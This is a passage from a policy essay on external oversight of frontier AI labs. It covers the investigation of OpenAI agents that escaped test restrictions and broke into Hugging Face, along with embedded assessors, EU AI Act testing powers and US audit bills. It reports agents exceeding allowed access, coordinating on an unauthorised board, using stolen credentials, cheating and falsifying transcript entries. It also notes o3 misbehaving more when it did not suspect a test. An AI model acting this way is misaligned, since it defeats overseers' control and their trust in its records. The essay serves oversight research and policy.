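| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with the outside investigators, who start that evening |
| 26 August | The investigators publish their report |

*Dates from Wijk and colleagues, except those for 16 and 20 July, which come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.*

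Hugging Face cut off the attackers a week before OpenAI worked out that they were its own agents. During that week, the agents got further into OpenAI's systems.

### Three investigators and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

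OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A report written after the first visit would have been based on roughly a fifth of those transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the rest, but it could have refused to do so.

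The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. These terms and the state of the evidence left large gaps:

- The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
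- They did not examine events before 26 June or after 13 July, or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs.
- They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

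A regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI resume such tests would need answers on most of these points. METR had said a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a narrower inquiry of this kind.

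Even the 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, since many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and describing an attacking agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

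OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that, apart from what the report itself identified, OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Because it comes from the evaluators themselves, the footnote is strong evidence that dependence on access influences how evaluators write.

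A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted the law to require investigations once an incident passes a set level of severity. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes without needing an invitation from the airline.

### What an official at the test would have seen

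A government official watching the ExploitGym test from the start could have confirmed before the run that OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access and had told them which method of attack they could use. But the agents got around the restrictions during the run, so a check beforehand might well have found nothing wrong. The same check would have found the problem in Irregular's exercises, where somebody had left a connection open.

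The official would then have had tens of thousands of agents to watch. If OpenAI launched 20,000, the low end of that description, only 6 per cent ever used the message board. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. The break-in also took place largely on a Saturday, when an official working office hours would have been off duty.

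The agents did leave signs, however. On the first evening, more than 50 of them joined the board within a few hours and posted over a thousand messages. In their reasoning, they discussed the board and the cheating openly, in language a person could understand. An official using a program to search all the transcripts for contact between agents might have raised the alarm two days before the attack. But that official would have been monitoring OpenAI's agents, a much larger job than confirming that the company had followed its test plan.

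Probably no one would have invited an official, either. The research model that did most of the damage was not meant for release, so a government that witnessed only the final tests of new products would not have encountered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that outside tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator and has an interest in deeper access, but the dates and the model involved support its argument.

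An assessor who had been at OpenAI since the spring might have done better. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. It isn't clear how many staff knew this at the time. If some did, an outsider who talked to them regularly could have asked what would happen when the same models received thousands of hacking tasks.

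### Four assessors at OpenAI

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.
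- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run METR sets its own priorities, and it can test the model at different stages of training. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
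- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the "primary audience" for this work is its own researchers.

Apollo, METR and Transluce have tasks that could produce bad news for OpenAI, but Goodfire's arrangement looks more like technical help. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a government should give it little weight as an independent check.

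Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full written reasoning. It can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce may request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

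Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. This is a serious restriction because an internal model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another internal model, it would report this to the committee but could not publish it.

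Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may withhold information from its assessors because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same principle applies to redactions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

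### Where the access falls short of Altman's promise

Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

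An OpenAI employee with a safety concern could therefore explain it to Apollo, but would have to let the company know first. At Boeing, the authorized representatives' doubts about the 737 MAX's software never reached the FAA. The requirement to let the company know probably matters more than the lack of Slack access, since an assessor who hears about a problem can at least ask for the relevant documents.

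OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety employees may make others at the company hesitate to talk to outside assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. The three dismissed employees know the company well, but they also have a personal dispute with it.

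Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and gives each assessor different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The objection about approval is weak if OpenAI uses its approval only to screen for security risks and conflicts of interest, as Transluce's agreement describes. Governments similarly have a say over which international inspectors may enter their nuclear sites. Control over whom the assessors may interview is harder to defend.

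OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says the programme fulfils September's voluntary White House pact, whose terms are looser than Altman's promise.

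The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but it does not explain why OpenAI chose a narrower assessment than the one METR had proposed in writing in October. OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Still, OpenAI's terms have improved in some ways since the summer. Evaluators in the monitoring exercise that ended in August could not independently disclose redactions, whereas Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. But none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

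### Anthropic after its own pledge

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI, and Amodei committed the company to a continuing arrangement. Anthropic has since chosen Accenture for an embedded assessment, despite their commercial ties. The value of the arrangement will depend on its terms. Accenture would need the freedom to follow up suspicions without a new agreement each time, and to publish the results. Anthropic also has to keep Accenture or a successor in place, because a single review would not fulfil a promise of continuing access.

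METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March came before the pledge, so they do not count towards fulfilling it, but they show that the company can host an outsider without stopping its work.

### Continuous presence and the objections to it

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose a much fuller arrangement than either company has yet described. Evaluators would be present continuously and would cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development. The developer would have to grant the evaluators' requests or explain its specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months.

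The developer would name a senior employee to be accountable for its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want governments to get involved later, as the practice matures, when other mechanisms have failed to resolve particularly serious concerns. They also list unannounced assessments as an option. These would matter most for evaluators who visit occasionally, because the developer could otherwise put things in order before they arrived.

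The proposal would have closed some of the gaps in the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators already inside OpenAI would have had legal agreements, accounts and knowledge of the systems on 20 July, rather than starting on 29 July. They could also have stayed to test the repairs. But the transcripts would have been just as long, and a permanent team would probably still depend on AI agents to read most of them.

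To protect trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, giving them company-owned devices and making them wait before joining a rival. They point out that developers' own employees may be able to move to a competitor immediately. OpenAI's programme includes waiting periods for assessors. Developers may also worry that a court could force an assessor to hand over its findings. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One, an American bank, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

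OpenAI already faces this risk. In the same week that the company announced its assessors, California sued it. The lawsuit concerns 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to limit what assessors write down. The public has an interest in fuller records, and a voluntary agreement leaves OpenAI to choose between that interest and its own.

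### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The inspectors work full-time at the plant but are employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses it, and the plant's owner does not choose them. The industry pays much of the cost through fees to the agency, so the inspectors' pay does not depend on pleasing one plant.

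Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent, gives nuclear inspectors a legal right of access. A plant's owner must open its records, premises and activities to inspection and give the inspectors free office space. Resident inspectors must also have "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to the usual rules on identification, security and radiation. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

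| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | OpenAI's programme of November 2026 | Resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Independent evaluation organisations | Four private organisations that OpenAI chose | The NRC |
| Time on site | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Continuous |
| Access | Similar to employees doing comparable work | Agreed models and records, and staff whom OpenAI approves | Similar to regular plant employees, by law |
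| A request the company dislikes | The company must explain a refusal | The company may refuse; Transluce can publish the refusal | The company has a legal duty to comply |
| A serious concern | Goes to the board, and later to government if unresolved | Transluce can take it to the board's safety committee | Goes to the NRC, which can order a shutdown |

A company can therefore give outsiders access similar to its employees' even where secrecy and physical safety are serious concerns. The plant owners give this access because they would otherwise lose their licences.

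Permanent inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were working there. Inspectors who are on site every day can ask to see almost anything, but they still have to know what to look for.

A government inspector at OpenAI would have a harder job than one at Davis-Besse. The NRC's inspectors compare what they see with the plant's licence and detailed technical limits, and they can tell the owner which condition it has broken. OpenAI needs no federal licence to train a model or to run a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents. An inspector who discovered the message board on 8 July could have told the company's managers and the government, but neither the inspector nor CAISSI could have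 ordered OpenAI to stop the test without new legal powers.

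## The European Union's power to test models itself

The European Union has some of the legal powers over AI developers that American officials lack. Under its 2024 AI Act, developers test their own models and report to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the reports leave doubts, the office can test a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent information requests but had not announced a test of any model.

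The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that these rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack and theft.

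### From a question to a fine

The Act gives the Commission four main powers:

1. **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can request the documents that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
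2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels by which other software sends requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the rules, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a developer's own promises legally binding.
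4. **Fines (Article 101).** A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Failing to provide access for an evaluation is one of the offences.

Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can carry out an evaluation only if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the strictest category.

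Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the second ground as an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The Act's wording is broader, allowing such investigations "in particular" after an alert, so an alert is not required. Neither ground requires an accident or evidence that the developer has broken the law, and the second does not require questioning the developer first.

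The Commission can fine a company without having tested its model. But before it can demand measures against a systemic risk under Article 93, it needs an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the AI Office never tested models, it would therefore give up part of its power to make them safer.

### Access up to an employee's level

The Act gives little detail on what access means in practice, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, specifies it. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), access to the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can also demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. These formal powers resemble the access of resident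 inspectors at American nuclear plants, although the regulation does not provide for inspectors to stay at the company permanently.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This would help keep test questions secret when a model stays on the developer's computers, though the Commission would still have to check that the logging was off.

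The Commission chooses the outside experts, either by appointing members of the scientific panel directly or through an open call. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. These rules handle conflicts of interest, the problem the Gujarat experiment exposed, better than most AI testing arrangements do. But the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, such as Apollo Research, got much of it by working with the developers.

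The Act lets developers release models without the AI Office's approval. But the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. UK AISI has no comparable power.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

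Under the code, outside evaluators should have tested a model long before the AI Office does. Appendix 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign the code to have both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators test a model, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, known as the safe reference model. The earlier model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The new model must raise no materially different danger, score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk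 published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three models of different sizes together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and that the other two have similar protections, it may not need to assess each one fully.

A new flagship model normally won't qualify for this exemption, because it usually scores higher than the last one. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and a weak harness could hide the difference between the two models.

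The second exemption applies if a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the lack of an outside test into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations do these evaluations, so a developer could sometimes use this exemption in good faith.

The evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the risk, this can include the model's written reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and results without permission.

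The same standards apply to the developer's own tests, which must use up-to-date elicitation that at least matches what a realistic attacker could achieve. A signatory that tested with a poor harness or a very low token limit would therefore break the code.

| | Outside evaluator under the code | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tester | The developer | The Commission |
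| When it happens | As part of the full risk assessment, unless an exemption applies | When the AI Office has one of the two grounds |
| Access | "Adequate" for the risk and the method | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to an employee's level |
| If the developer refuses | It breaks a voluntary code and may have to show how else it complies with the Act | The Commission can fine it |

interface's *Position Statement*, by a European think tank, called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting of the code, and reported growing opposition from industry. The code's voluntary status still matters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com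 IA* (2026). The Act's article on these developers requires evaluations without saying that outsiders must do them. A company that has not signed could therefore argue that its own tests are enough.

Companies that declined to sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission by other means that they comply, according to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

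### Apollo's case for deeper access

The meaning of "adequate" is open to argument. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only a model's answers can no longer test properly for deception, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. In an earlier project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model to remove passages where it suspected a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Testers who can only send questions and read replies cannot run this experiment.

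Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the model's full reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards and the means to train it further. It also wants them to get an equivalent of any access the developer's own testers used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it, and proposes that EU guidelines spell this out. Apollo would benefit commercially from such a rule, but the o3 result is a good reason to take its argument seriously. More access creates more ways to leak a model. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments, but researchers have yet to work out the technical details.

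### Questions since August, but no announced test

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act and depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Officials had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview but had not begun discussing access, while UK AISI had already tested that model.

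In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, in two sets. In the first, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, so the total number of requests is a poor measure of how much it asked about safety testing.

The office then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some incidents from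 the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates those replies to 24 November.

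Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside it. The Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of its internal research. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the companies' lawyers are right, the AI Office has much weaker powers over the internal models that caused most of the damage than over released products.

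### Who would do the testing

A right to a model's weights is of little use to the AI Office without staff who can work with them. When the code was published in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They praised the office's existing technical staff but said it had too few. They cited UK AISI as an example to follow because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates, hires quickly and seeks out candidates from leading developers, although it has no regulation to enforce.

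The chairs also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow the latest AI research. That may have improved, since in November 2026 the office gave its Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, a review of new AI abilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Outside experts can fill some gaps. The scientific panel has 60 members, and the Commission can hire other specialists for a particular test. But the AI Office's own staff still have to choose which risk to test, judge the experts' methods and defend the result against a developer's engineers and lawyers. The office also needs enough computing power and staff time to elicit a model's abilities well, or it may endorse a score that understates them.

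### Does a power that is seldom used still work?

Developers have good reason to fear an official test even if one is unlikely. A company with a yearly turnover of 20 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 600 million, so a one in a hundred chance of paying it would justify spending up to 6 million to avoid it. The company also can't know which model the office will choose or what it will ask the model to do. Embellishing an answer to an information request is riskier when the Commission can check the answer against the model. The guidelines also give developers a reason to sign the code, because signing makes official tests less likely, though it commits them to stricter tests of their own.

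The small number of companies also helps. If the office tested models from three different developers a year, chosen at random, each developer would face a 20 per cent chance of a test that year if there were 15 developers, or 60 per cent if there were five. A car regulator would need thousands of tests to put comparable pressure on the makers of every model of car.

The opposing argument is that developers respond more to what a regulator does than to the powers it holds. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off inaccurate auditors, but false readings became much rarer only after a reform that included re-measurements. EU law now requires member states to test a minimum number of cars already on the market, but the AI Act sets no minimum for models.

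The process is also slow. The office was still assessing answers more than three months after its first requests, and an evaluation would add the time needed to consult the Board, agree on technical access and run the tests. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Politics may slow the Commission further, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

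Early evidence on whether enforcement disciplines developers is mixed. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before its release in September, a month after enforcement began. The code suggests at least 20 for most tests. This doesn't prove a violation, since the code gives the figure as an example and OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer. But the short testing period suggests that OpenAI didn't expect the AI Office to check.

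Four months is also too short to conclude that the Commission will never test a model, and new regulators normally start by asking questions. While unused, the power probably has the most influence on things that officials can verify from documents, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the model and for how long. It has less influence on elicitation, because a report can be accurate without revealing that the developer used a weak harness. To pressure developers to improve elicitation, the AI Office would have to run some tests itself and sometimes get a higher score than the developer did.

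## Audit laws and draft bills in the United States

Congress has not given any US agency a right to test frontier models like the one the European Commission has. Some states now require developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The White House relies on a voluntary agreement, while members of Congress have drafted competing bills that range from private audits to government evaluators inside the companies. The value of an audit depends heavily on whether auditors judge the developer against its own plan or against a standard written by someone else.

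### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 calculations. Stricter rules apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As Kodama and Chen explain, these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their models from theft. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

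The developer still writes the framework, and because its promises are binding, it has some reason to promise less. A developer that promises to test a model's hacking skills with 100 million tokens and uses one million breaks the law, but the state will struggle to show a violation if the developer promised only "appropriate" tests. The fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

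California's officials learn about problems mainly from the companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and every three months large developers must summarise the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations. In describing the law, Kodama and Chen mention no duty to hire an auditor and no right for officials to attend a test, so a worried employee may be the person most likely to alert the state to a misleading published result.

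Two newer California laws deal with auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As the outlet describes them, neither law provides for officials to attend the tests.

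On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further. The state would set baseline standards, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 813 and AB 1405 seem mainly to regulate auditors without requiring every developer to hire one, since the recommendations propose making independent testing compulsory.

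Illinois has gone further on that point with SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of the new rules for businesses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Neither Tam nor Kodama and Chen mention officials observing tests under these laws.

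### What a compliance auditor has to check

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, gives the most precise description of a compliance audit. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors. Trahan's office says the bill would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Illinois' audits may therefore resemble those in the bill, though the details could differ.

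Under the July text, a "large" developer is one with more than 50 million dollars in revenue and at least 1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its published framework;
- any material departure from the framework, and the reason for it;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
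- how the auditor worked, what information the auditor saw, and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, but the company may insist on the auditor working on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The bill does not require the auditor to repeat any test. An auditor could ask to rerun a test, but could also meet the requirement by reading the logs and interviewing the engineers.

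A compliance audit has the same weakness as witnessing when the test plan is poor. If a company promises only one million tokens per attempt in its framework and its logs show one million, it has complied, even if the model could have done far more with ten million. Unlike a witness, an auditor may learn from the company's records that engineers tried five harnesses the week before and kept the weakest. But if the company never promised in its framework to use the strongest harness, the auditor might have no violation to report.

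### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and whether they follow their own plans. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers.

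Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against the chance of an attack on a hospital network. Nobody can measure either well, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

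Each applicant for a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Verifiers could therefore run their own tests, but the text leaves the minimum requirements to later regulations. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If officials sent a different verifier, which the text doesn't require, the extra assessment would resemble the surprise re-checks in Gujarat.

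Some of the bill's terms are better than those evaluators have negotiated. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The assessments would also cover internal use of models, which matters because an unreleased model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that violated its duties could face penalties of $1 million a day.

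The payment rules are a weaker part of the design. The developer hires the verifier and, for the yearly audit, may pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That condition would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where auditors could hope to win next year's contract by being lenient. The Under Secretary's rules must, however, provide for revoking a verifier's licence if models it verified lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company failed to act. But a verifier can lose a client immediately, and its mistakes may take years to come to light. Verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may be necessary to attract firms to the work but gives them less reason to be careful.

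The July text does not provide for officials to watch a developer's tests. Officials would receive reports and could read them unredacted, but they would learn about the tests only from the company and the people it hired.

### Two ways to stop a model

In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a rival draft that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The story, from Reuters, relied on a report in Politico. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the outcome.

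Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use similar thresholds for danger, and both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act counts the 72 hours from when the verifier concludes that the risk is imminent, while Anthropic's draft, as Politico described it, counts them from when the evaluator completes the assessment. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment might therefore be able to wait five weeks to report it.

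| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How it starts | A provisional order on a preliminary finding, for up to 45 days | A request to the court |
| How long it can last | 90 days after a final order, and renewable | Not given in the press accounts |
| What the company can do | Ask for a hearing within 10 days; sue after a final order | Argue its case before the judge |

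The main difference is whether the government must persuade a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model before hearing from the company if the danger was too close to allow notice. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would presumably keep running until the judge ruled. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers for about two days, so even a quick ruling might have come too late.

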